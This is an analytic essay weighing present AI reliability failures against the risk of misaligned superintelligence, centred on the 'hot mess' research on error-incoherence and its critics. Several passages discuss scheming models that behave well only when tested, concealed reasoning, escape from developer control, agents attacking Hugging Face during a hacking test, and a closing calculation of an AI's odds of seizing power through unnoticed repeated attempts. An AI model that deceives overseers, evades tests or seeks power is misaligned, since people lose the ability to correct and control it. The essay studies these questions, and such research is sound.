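The trials must also resemble real use, which is much easier to arrange for a flight computer than for a chatbot. A chatbot that correctly answers three hundred questions about adult doses may still be unreliable about doses for children. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that representative tests of general-purpose systems are hard to design and that some faults appear only in real settings.

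Companies test their models before release, but mostly for general ability and certain dangers, and they largely decide for themselves when the results are good enough. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. This case concerns misuse rather than the model's error rate, but an aircraft maker could not release a product on those terms. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares outside verification of AI with financial audits and supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create independent oversight.

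A regulator can avoid this difficulty by certifying the product instead of the model. It can assess a tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, whatever else the underlying model can do. Raji and colleagues credit the US Food and Drug Administration with taking this kind of performance seriously in its guidance on medical software. But if the supplier replaces the model inside the tool, the old evidence may no longer apply.

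### Where its holders differ

Raji and colleagues are mainly concerned with products that do not do what their makers claim. They collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of an AI or data-driven product had reportedly caused harm. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as detect criminality from a face. Others had design faults, broke down outside the laboratory, or did less than advertised. They argue that it makes no sense to weigh a product's drawbacks against its benefits until someone has shown that it works. The cases all predate ChatGPT, and because they come from a database of reported incidents and controversies, they do not show how often AI products fail.

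Khlaaf is more concerned with uses where a system that mostly works is not good enough. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) objects that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected the present use of AI for military surveillance and target selection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that defence systems must meet established risk thresholds, with no exemption for language models. The AI Now Institute contrasts the standards that have long governed nuclear systems with the way governments now adopt military AI. In its account, fear of existential risk and of losing an arms race has become an excuse for using systems that nobody has properly tested.

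The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument depends on separating the invention of new methods from the development of applications and from the decision to adopt them. A new method may appear within months, but a hospital can take years to reorganise its work around it. They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning a society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. Narayanan writes of the world's readiness for such risks, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*: "We have work to do but we're on track."

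Cal Newport, another computer scientist, joined the argument in September 2026 after a week of alarming news. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

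Newport answers in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks the harm comes from companies that take risks in pursuit of it. His example is an OpenAI experiment that summer, in which AI agents working on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. For the near future, though, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He therefore agrees with Khlaaf about priorities but does not claim that present systems could cause a catastrophe.

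### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Present failures could still matter for existential risk if many smaller harms can add up to a permanent one. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up over years, as smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, which results from many individually minor emissions.

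She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have already weakened society when a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. AI systems whose small errors had been tolerable now make larger ones because conditions have changed, and the disruption spreads to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

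In this story, most of the damage comes from people who misuse AI and from AI's effects on the economy, while errors make the crisis worse once it has begun. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly class accidents as something that amplifies other risks.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but the world recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

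### The objection from fast progress

Several people who put present failures first have badly underestimated AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argued that urgent harms should come first, partly because the growth of training runs had "hit a wall". It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. That assessment has held up poorly. The best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of non-verbal reasoning, early in 2026 and had solved it by September, as one of Newport's readers pointed out to him. The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence against the claim that these systems do not work, because breaking into a company takes skill.

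Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that a fear of AI working too well presupposes that it works at all. The future system that people fear would have to work, but the failures of present systems don't settle whether it will. A danger that is hard to measure can still be large, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

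Newport's answer depends on a forecast that superintelligence is many innovations away, and recent forecasts of slow progress have done badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is better because it does not require progress to be slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that advanced AI could transform society. They argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will, and that alignment is only one of the defences society needs.

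Another reply is that more capable models may still not be reliable enough, because people give them more to do. If a model's error rate falls to a tenth while its use in critical work grows a hundredfold, the number of errors rises tenfold. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, looked for points of agreement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Both sides thought that rare errors could keep AI unsuitable for the most demanding settings until at least 2029.

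These replies show that present errors will keep mattering, but they are less convincing as a reason to put those errors first, because fast progress also brings any danger from superintelligence closer.

### The objection from ordinary safety engineering

Engineers build safe aircraft from parts that sometimes fail, so perhaps they can treat a language model as one more unreliable part. The usual method is redundancy. If two independent checks each miss 1% of errors, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. But if the checks tend to miss the same errors, as when both use the same model, close to 1% could still get through.

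Human checks can also fail when reviewers don't think they can question a system's results. Raji and colleagues describe an algorithm that Idaho built from corrupt data to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients suddenly lost much of their support. The officials who reviewed appeals said that questioning the results was beyond their authority and expertise.

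Khlaaf's main reply is that the methods exist but the people in charge do not use them. She told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. When the Pentagon awarded four contracts for frontier AI, she told the news site DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the contracts allowed. She added that the Pentagon had recently halved the size of its operational testing office.

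This concedes much of the objection, because Khlaaf is asking for ordinary safety engineering. If she is right, governments could remove much of the danger by requiring it. Perrow would have been less confident, because he thought no amount of engineering would make some systems safe enough. He argued that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons altogether. The equivalent for AI would be to keep models out of certain uses however well they do in tests.

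## The view that more capable systems will fail incoherently

Some researchers expect highly capable AI to fail mostly through accidents like those Perrow describes, in which nobody means any harm. They doubt that a system pursues one goal more steadily as it becomes more intelligent. If they are right, an AI running a power station would be more likely to lose track of what it was doing than to seize the station as part of a plan.

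### The hot mess essay

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google and now at Anthropic, proposed this idea in a 2023 essay. He argued that the usual story of a misaligned superintelligence depends on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent AI will come to direct everything it does towards a single goal, as in Bostrom's paperclip story. He called this supercoherence, meaning behaviour far more consistent than that of any person or institution, and saw no reason to assume that intelligence produces it.

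His main counterexample was people. They are the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans, which makes them "a hot mess". He also thought that when language models go wrong, they rarely seem to be pursuing a rival goal. Their behavior is usually badly thought out, and it depends on wording and chance. Acting only in the service of one goal is also a severe restriction, and he expected it to become harder to meet as systems became more complex.

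He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances who all had a PhD or were working towards one. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Without knowing his hypothesis, five people ranked all the entries by intelligence and another six ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

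Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot study, and it has serious weaknesses. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been ranking different things. Readers on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, suspected that some judges had rated how easy each entry was to describe. A thermostat, for example, seems coherent because it does only one thing, but it will keep heating a room even when the window is open.

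The list of institutions also has a selection problem. An organisation usually needs to be either clever or well run to become famous, so few that are neither make the list. This alone could make cleverness and good management look opposed among the institutions listed. The survey is evidence of how a few scientists use two vague words, but it tells us very little about future AI.

Sohl-Dickstein also qualified his argument in the essay, suggesting that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total grows tenfold while the fraction halves, the system is still five times as effective as before. Critics of the essay have replied that a superintelligence would not need to be very coherent to defeat people.

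### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the judges with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used a standard way of dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and their average. Suppose a thermometer reads 23 degrees and then 21 when the true temperature is 20. The average reading is 22, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. Each reading is 1 degree from the average, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to 5, which is also the average of the squared errors (9 and 1).

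The researchers then defined

error-incoherence = variance / error

The thermometer's score is 1/5, or 0.2. A score of 0 means a system makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

They treated bias as the sign of a misaligned goal and variance as the sign of a hot mess. This makes some sense, because a skilled system with the wrong goal would know how to reach it and would have little reason to pursue it on some runs and not others, so its failures should look alike. But consistent failures don't necessarily indicate a wrong goal, since GPT-5.2's error on the car wash question was all bias with no visible goal behind it.

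The main experiments tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a broad range of school and professional subjects). They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, and answered questions about, for example, whether they would accept being switched off.

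Every estimate used at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers ran each question with ten sets of worked examples, three times per set. They ran each of the 500 programming tasks 30 times and recorded which of the program's automatic tests passed. In a check with 100 samples per question, the averages stabilized after about 30 samples, although the figures for individual questions could still change.

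### Errors vary more when models reason for longer

Errors varied more between runs when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true for all these tasks and models, and Hägele and colleagues regard it as their most robust finding.

Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, grouping them by whether they were longer or shorter than the model's median attempt. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts. The programming tasks gave a similar result when the researchers grouped attempts by number of actions.

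A critic on LessWrong doubted that this result shows anything about the models. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, but a long enough argument can lead to any of them, so longer attempts would produce more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. The experiment does not rule this out, so the link between length and variation is well supported but its cause is still uncertain.

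Giving models a larger reasoning budget did not have the same effect. It improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think models used the extra reasoning to backtrack and correct mistakes. This suggests that length does not by itself make errors more incoherent. When an attempt runs much longer than usual, the model may simply have got lost.

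### Larger models and a trained optimiser

The effect of model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. As model size increased, the remaining errors therefore became less incoherent on easier questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest.

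This pattern was weaker in two other model families. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM points out that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. RobertM thinks that some of the upward slopes elsewhere, including those for Qwen3, are noise. The safest conclusion seems to be that size makes errors less random on easy questions and has little consistent effect on the hardest.

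The researchers found a much clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best available value. Here the best value was the lowest point of a smooth bowl, given by the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position (four numbers), b is the lowest point, and A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. The training data came from 20,000 paths that a conventional optimiser took down the bowl. Given a position written out as digits, the network had to predict the next step. The researchers then started each network from 4,096 places, let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps, and looked at where it ended up.

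The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. As they got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently. If large AI systems develop in the same order, a powerful but imperfect one would have roughly the right goal but pursue it erratically.

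An experiment on a bowl-shaped function is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The networks ran at temperature zero, without sampling, so the variance here is the scatter between runs from different starting points. This scatter may persist simply because the conventional optimiser took steps of fixed length, which cannot settle exactly on the lowest point. Even a network that imitated the optimiser perfectly would probably show a little scatter around that point and almost no bias.

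### Averaging several attempts

Combining answers reduces error-incoherence in a way that theory predicts exactly. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of E. Averaging independent answers divides their variance by E and leaves the bias alone, so if V is the original variance and B the bias,

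error-incoherence = (V/E) / (B² + V/E)

If variance initially accounts for half of a model's error, averaging four answers reduces that share to 20%, and averaging 32 reduces it to 3%. In the experiment, variance did fall in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to groups of 32.

The researchers note that averaging does not help with irreversible actions, but they expect other kinds of error correction to work similarly. An example would be an agent that checks a draft before sending it.

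### How a model can improve and look less coherent

The measure has an odd property that is easiest to see with a task that a model can only pass or fail. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of runs that pass. The right result is 1 and the average result is p, which gives

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

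On a single task, then, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that passes 95% of the time scores 0.95, close to the maximum, and one that passes 5% of the time scores 0.05.

With several tasks, one adds up the bias and the variance across tasks before dividing. Suppose a model passes task A nine times in ten and always fails task B. After an upgrade, it still passes A nine times in ten and now passes B half the time.

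| | Success on A | Success on B | Total bias² | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 | 0.09 / 1.10 = 0.08 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.60 = 0.57 |

The upgraded model fails 30% of the time instead of 55%, yet its error-incoherence is seven times as high. Improvement can also lower error-incoherence. If the upgraded model had never failed task A but still failed task B every time, its error-incoherence would have dropped from 0.08 to 0.

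The figure is correct. For pass-or-fail tasks, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried the task again. That chance was 8% before the upgrade and 57% after. Failures have become more random, which is useful to know when deciding whether to retry. But the figure rose only because the model began to succeed at something it could not do before, not because it became worse at sticking to a purpose.

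This weakens any claim that larger models are more incoherent. Some of the rise in incoherence on the hardest questions could come from large models sometimes solving problems that small ones never solve. The multiple-choice results used probabilities for each option, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but the same effect can occur.

The finding about length is harder to explain this way, because models did worse on questions that took them longer, and on any single pass-or-fail task a lower success rate means lower error-incoherence. The mix of tasks still matters, though, since error-incoherence is higher across tasks that a model sometimes passes than across a group in which it always passes some and always fails the rest.

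The measure can also miss real disorder. In the programming experiment, if an agent broke a program in a different way on each of 30 runs but failed the same automated test every time, its error-incoherence on that test would be 0.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the raw data from the hot mess experiments and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend, with larger models being more consistent. Both results can be true of the same data because conventional measures count getting the same question right every time as consistency, whereas error-incoherence measures only how the remaining error is divided.

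### The forecast of industrial accidents

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues predicted that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the steady pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Sohl-Dickstein's essay had already given a reason to fear such a future less. A misaligned and supercoherent AI might cooperate until its goal conflicted with people's interests, but an incoherent one would make visible mistakes throughout its development, so people would get warnings, as they usually do with unsafe machinery.

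The forecast annoyed many readers on LessWrong. RobertM objected first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English it suggests a confused mind, but the paper used it for a share of error, and readers who confused the two meanings would conclude that capable AI is too muddled to carry out a plan. One of the paper's authors largely conceded this, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and added that the experiments had not covered other relevant kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes overall.

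The team then revised its wording. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website still uses "incoherence" and describes models as becoming more incoherent as they reason for longer. A later version uses "error-incoherence" and applies the claim to the models' failures rather than to the models themselves. The team also changed the blog post to call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, but defended the paper.

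They did not settle their disagreement about size. RobertM said that coherence had stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. Those two settings were the 2023 survey and the bowl, so RobertM has the stronger case for real language models. But Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less random, fits the data well.

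#### A large share of a small error

RobertM also saw no reason to be reassured by a high incoherence score. He asked readers to imagine a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. Nearly all its error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

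Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program but thought the first model would be much better to face, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ between copies and from one day to the next. His argument is somewhat persuasive, since seizing power would presumably take many steps and perhaps many copies working together. But he assumes that random errors on exam questions indicate whether a model's goals would also be random, and the experiments do not test that.

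#### Inability and propensity

RobertM objected that the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. Their bias therefore measured a lack of ability. Its rapid fall shows that larger networks are more able, but not that an AI will acquire the right goals before it becomes dangerous.

Sohl-Dickstein said he was confused by the distinction. He argued that trends measured in toy systems have often continued up to the most capable models, so he trusts them more than thought experiments about superintelligence. However, that record mostly concerns total error, which has fallen predictably as developers made models larger. It is less clear that the ratio between two parts of the error will be as predictable, and the mixed results for real language models are not encouraging.

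#### What the tests cannot see

Some people worry about a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in tests so that it can pursue its own goal later. RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes this case away. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer consistently brings about the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would show up as bias. They would show up that way only if the tests included situations in which it stopped pretending. Otherwise, its few visible errors might be ordinary slips, and its error-incoherence could be high.

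*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) raises a related problem, which is that the method works only where someone already knows the right answer. Kinne worries most about systems that keep passing their checks while their outputs slowly become less accurate, for instance as a developer updates a model that a hospital approved long before. This drift would appear as growing bias if the outputs were compared with up-to-date answers, but she thinks organisations often check a system once and then assume that it stays reliable. Kinne has a commercial interest because she founded a company that offers a way of detecting such drift. She accepts the experiments, and her criticism applies mainly to anyone who would base regulations on the forecast.

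The score also does not separate the causes of an error, as *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues. An agent that deletes important files may have read a warning but lost track of it thousands of words later, never looked for a warning, or considered the warning and gone ahead anyway. To tell these cases apart, the post suggests repeating the warning just before the dangerous step and, if the agent still fails, offering it a chance to ask for more information. If it fails even then, that would point to a problem with its values. The post predicts that these changes would prevent most failures, but it reports no test results.

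#### Random systems and trained ones

Hägele and colleagues supported their experiments with a theoretical argument. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its next state follows from its present one by a rule. Systems that steadily optimise one fixed quantity are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems. The paper concludes that we should not expect AI to behave like an optimiser without considerable effort to make it one.

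RobertM let Claude Opus 4.5 answer this. According to its answer, systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet language models produce it all the time. Developers train systems for exactly the properties they want rather than picking them at random.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed with Claude's answer and said his point was that every useful property takes work, including both steady optimisation and the right goal. He added that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. His reply is fair, but it leaves the theoretical argument with little to contribute, because if training can produce either property, only evidence about training can show which will come first.

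### Evidence from other kinds of coherence

Error-incoherence is only one kind of incoherence. Another is having preferences that conflict, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but not A to C. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had this kind of conflict less often, and the largest had it less than 1% of the time. Larger models' choices also looked increasingly like those of an agent with a fixed scale of values, which is the opposite of what the hot mess theory would predict.

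*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested such preferences more strictly by changing the options slightly. Improving the option that a model already prefers should never make it switch to the other one, but models often did switch. Reasoning appeared to help more than size. The smallest model tested scored 58.2% with reasoning, while two larger versions scored 54.1% and 41.3% without it. These results do not support the idea that larger models have more coherent values, but they also do not fit the simple view that more reasoning makes models less coherent.

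Probabilities offer a further check. Suppose a model gives rain a 30% chance, and thinks a match has an 80% chance of being called off if it rains and a 10% chance if it stays dry. The overall chance of a cancellation should then be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%

A model contradicts itself if it answers 50% when asked directly but its other answers imply a different probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested leading models for such contradictions and found that the length of their reasoning did not predict how well the numbers agreed. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and within each model, a wording that drew out more reasoning made no clear difference to coherence. The link between longer reasoning and scattered errors may therefore not extend to coherence in general.

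Graham and colleagues looked for outright contradictions. They argue that a perfectly coherent model could still give varying answers if a question was ambiguous or the model had no preference between the options. In one of the hot mess experiments, for example, Sonnet 4 switched in almost every run between two answers to a question about being disconnected. Its goals may have been unstable, but it may also have had no preference and had to pick a letter anyway.

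They therefore wrote 175 short questions that either had high stakes or a clear answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of replies that take each position, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and the number e^H gives the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all the replies agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if one reply in 20 dissents. Sixteen mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged just 1.06. Graham and colleagues chose the questions so that only glaring contradictions would count, so this does not prove that the models are coherent, but it does suggest that some of the incoherence in other studies has more innocent causes.

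The results were very different for models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. One of these, trained to write insecure computer code, averaged about 2.4 positions. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. This is some of the better evidence for the hot mess view, because such models are often used as stand-ins for an AI with bad goals, yet they do not behave like an agent with settled goals. However, the disorder may come from the narrow training that produces them. In two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing ordinary examples into the training data brought coherence back to normal.

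### Why badly chosen training goals matter more on this view

One might expect a paper that forecasts accidents to recommend work on preventing accidents. Hägele and colleagues instead conclude that researchers should pay relatively more attention to reward hacking and to badly specified training goals. Their reason is that bias has two possible sources:

bias = (average behaviour − what training rewarded) + (what training rewarded − what people wanted)

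Suppose a developer rewards a customer service agent for ending conversations quickly. If the agent ends them more slowly than it could, the first gap is responsible. The second gap appears when the agent has learned to end them as quickly as possible and does so without solving customers' problems. A more capable model will close the first gap, and its variance should shrink too, but it can't close the second, because only the developer can change what training rewards.

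Suppose the second gap contributes 0.01 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.09. Variance then makes up 90% of the error, and the model looks like a hot mess. That share falls to 47% if later models reduce the variance to a tenth of its original value, and to 8% if they reduce it to a hundredth. In the last case the model makes far fewer errors, but nearly all of the remaining error comes from consistently pursuing what the developer mistakenly asked for.

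The hot mess experiments could not show this happening, because exam answers and software tests left little room for a gap between what the researchers measured and what they wanted. The paper acknowledges this and raises the concern that the gap would dominate wherever training goals are poor. Its forecast of accidents is therefore a reason to be less afraid of an AI that develops a goal by chance and pursues it relentlessly, but not of an AI that faithfully pursues a goal its developers chose badly.

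## The view that present errors say little about superintelligence

People who put misaligned superintelligence first can accept nearly everything in the hot mess experiments, because they think today's mistakes tell us little about a far more capable system. They have four main arguments:

- Errors cost money, so developers will get rid of them while the harder problem remains.
- Today's models may not be the kind of system the worry is about.
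- Humans dominate other species without being coherent.
- Societies recover from accidents but may get no second attempt with a superintelligence.

Only the argument about second attempts comes close to justifying this priority by itself. The others mostly remove reasons for doubting it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on hallucination

The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's outputs look right, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both a reason and the ability to stop people from correcting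 it. They are unusually certain of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI's "moral clarity" with the uncertainty of most people in AI safety, including himself.

*Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), in the book's online supplement, responds to the objection in its title with the example of a legal brief. Real briefs cite cases and never say that the lawyer doesn't know the law, so a model trained on them invents cases, much as DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Kalai. Telling the model to say "I don't know" may not help, because it may keep writing in the voice of a lawyer who does know.

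Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such errors limit what AI can do, since work like building a moon rocket takes long chains of reasoning with very few mistakes. They don't know whether unreliability will hold AI back for years or whether one clever idea will remove it and push AI past a critical threshold. They say the answer "doesn't matter much" to their argument, because someone will eventually build reliable AI, with or without language models.

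They treat present errors as poor evidence of how capable future AI will be. But they do think hallucination shows that training can give a model a different aim from the one its users have in mind, such as sounding like a lawyer instead of writing a usable brief.

### Errors cost money

A law firm will pay more for a model whose citations it can trust than for one whose citations it has to check. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce errors, and many people are working on it. This commercial pressure works because customers notice false citations. It would work less well on a model that behaved properly only because it expected to be tested, since that model would look like a well-behaved one and sell just as well.

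Meanwhile, the danger from misalignment may grow. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable models can do more reasoning that nobody can read, which makes it easier to deceive their developers without being caught. People will give them more freedom and check their work less, because that is more productive. The models will also be better at acquiring power if they try.

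However, commercial pressure does not always eliminate errors. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that hallucination may be a stubborn problem, since it has persisted for several years despite developers' strong incentive to fix it. They add that models trained to satisfy users have learned to flatter people and still hallucinate.

The moon rocket example also shows that errors matter to forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. If a superintelligence must be reliable, persistent errors are evidence that it is further away.

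Even if every ordinary error disappeared, that would not show that misalignment was a serious problem. Customers don't want agents that pursue aims of their own, so the commercial pressure that removes ordinary errors might remove much of the misalignment too. Fading errors would justify prioritizing the risks of superintelligence only if there were a separate reason to think that misalignment would stay hidden or resist training.

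### A different kind of system

According to an argument made on LessWrong in 2023, present models provide almost no evidence about the systems Yudkowsky fears. Those fears began with the example of people, who can plan in private and deceive one another. People who are good at this can gain power over millions, and people with slightly different values have often become bitter enemies, as the history of heresy shows. A machine that planned better and had stranger values would be dangerous for the same reasons.

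On this account, language models belonged to another class. They seemed to respond to prompts with something like trained reflexes, without working towards a hidden plan, and would not become dangerous in this way even at a thousand times the size. But a system that cannot plot against anyone because it cannot plan in private is also unable to found a new science. Companies want AI that can do that, so they will eventually change the design.

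The danger in that case comes from an outdated conclusion. Suppose an engineer correctly concludes that language models are safe, then makes a small change to remove an annoying limitation and still treats the result as a language model. If that limitation was also what made the model safe, her conclusion no longer applies, but nothing prompts her to check it.

Critics replied that an AI no smarter than a person could still transform the world if it was cheap and ran a hundred times as fast. They also thought an AI agent might automate research while doing all its serious planning in written text that people could read. Evidence from language models would then be directly relevant. Others doubted that the text would keep reflecting the models' actual reasoning, because training may reward them for concealing it.

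Recent progress also seems to weaken the argument. Its supporters expected language models to remain an ordinary technology that would not revolutionise research, but the models now seem to be speeding up AI research considerably. Developers may already have made the crucial change, for instance by training models on long chains of reasoning, in which case today's models do provide relevant evidence. Otherwise, a system can be very capable without hidden planning, and ability and danger are less closely linked than the argument requires.

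This view's greatest weakness is that it applies equally to alarming evidence. If GPT-5.2's advice to walk to the car wash is not evidence about superintelligence, then neither is a test in which a current model deceives its developers, or the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Without such evidence, the case for worrying depends on the comparison with people and on theory.

A more modest version of this view is easier to defend. Bad behaviour in a weak model shows that training can produce it, but good behaviour may not last in a stronger model. This justifies treating the two kinds of evidence somewhat differently. Still, knowing that training can produce deception doesn't tell us how often it would do so in a superintelligence. The argument therefore supports uncertainty, which isn't enough to decide what to prioritize.

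### Winning without coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's example of people as a hot mess can also support the opposite side. People are incoherent, yet they decide the fate of nearly every other large animal. Orcas would be much safer living beside worms than beside people, even if the worms behaved more consistently. People have also wiped out many species unintentionally by clearing forests or draining marshes.

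In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the Alignment Forum's discussion of the essay, a commenter rejected the idea that most work on AI risk assumes an AI more coherent than people. The commenter was planning for AIs about as messy as humans. Less coherent systems would struggle to take over the world, the commenter added, but also to compete in the market with more coherent ones. Companies might therefore select for coherence without intending to.

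These arguments answer an objection to the fear of superintelligence, but they don't show that any particular AI could defeat humanity. Redwood Research points out that an AI that had escaped its developer's control would still have to outcompete humanity, which would require it to be very capable. An incoherent system would also have to be competent enough to make up for its mistakes.

How competent depends partly on whether people notice the mistakes. Suppose seizing power takes 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

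0.95^50 ≈ 7.7%

If nobody notices the failures and the AI can make 30 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.077)^30 ≈ 91%

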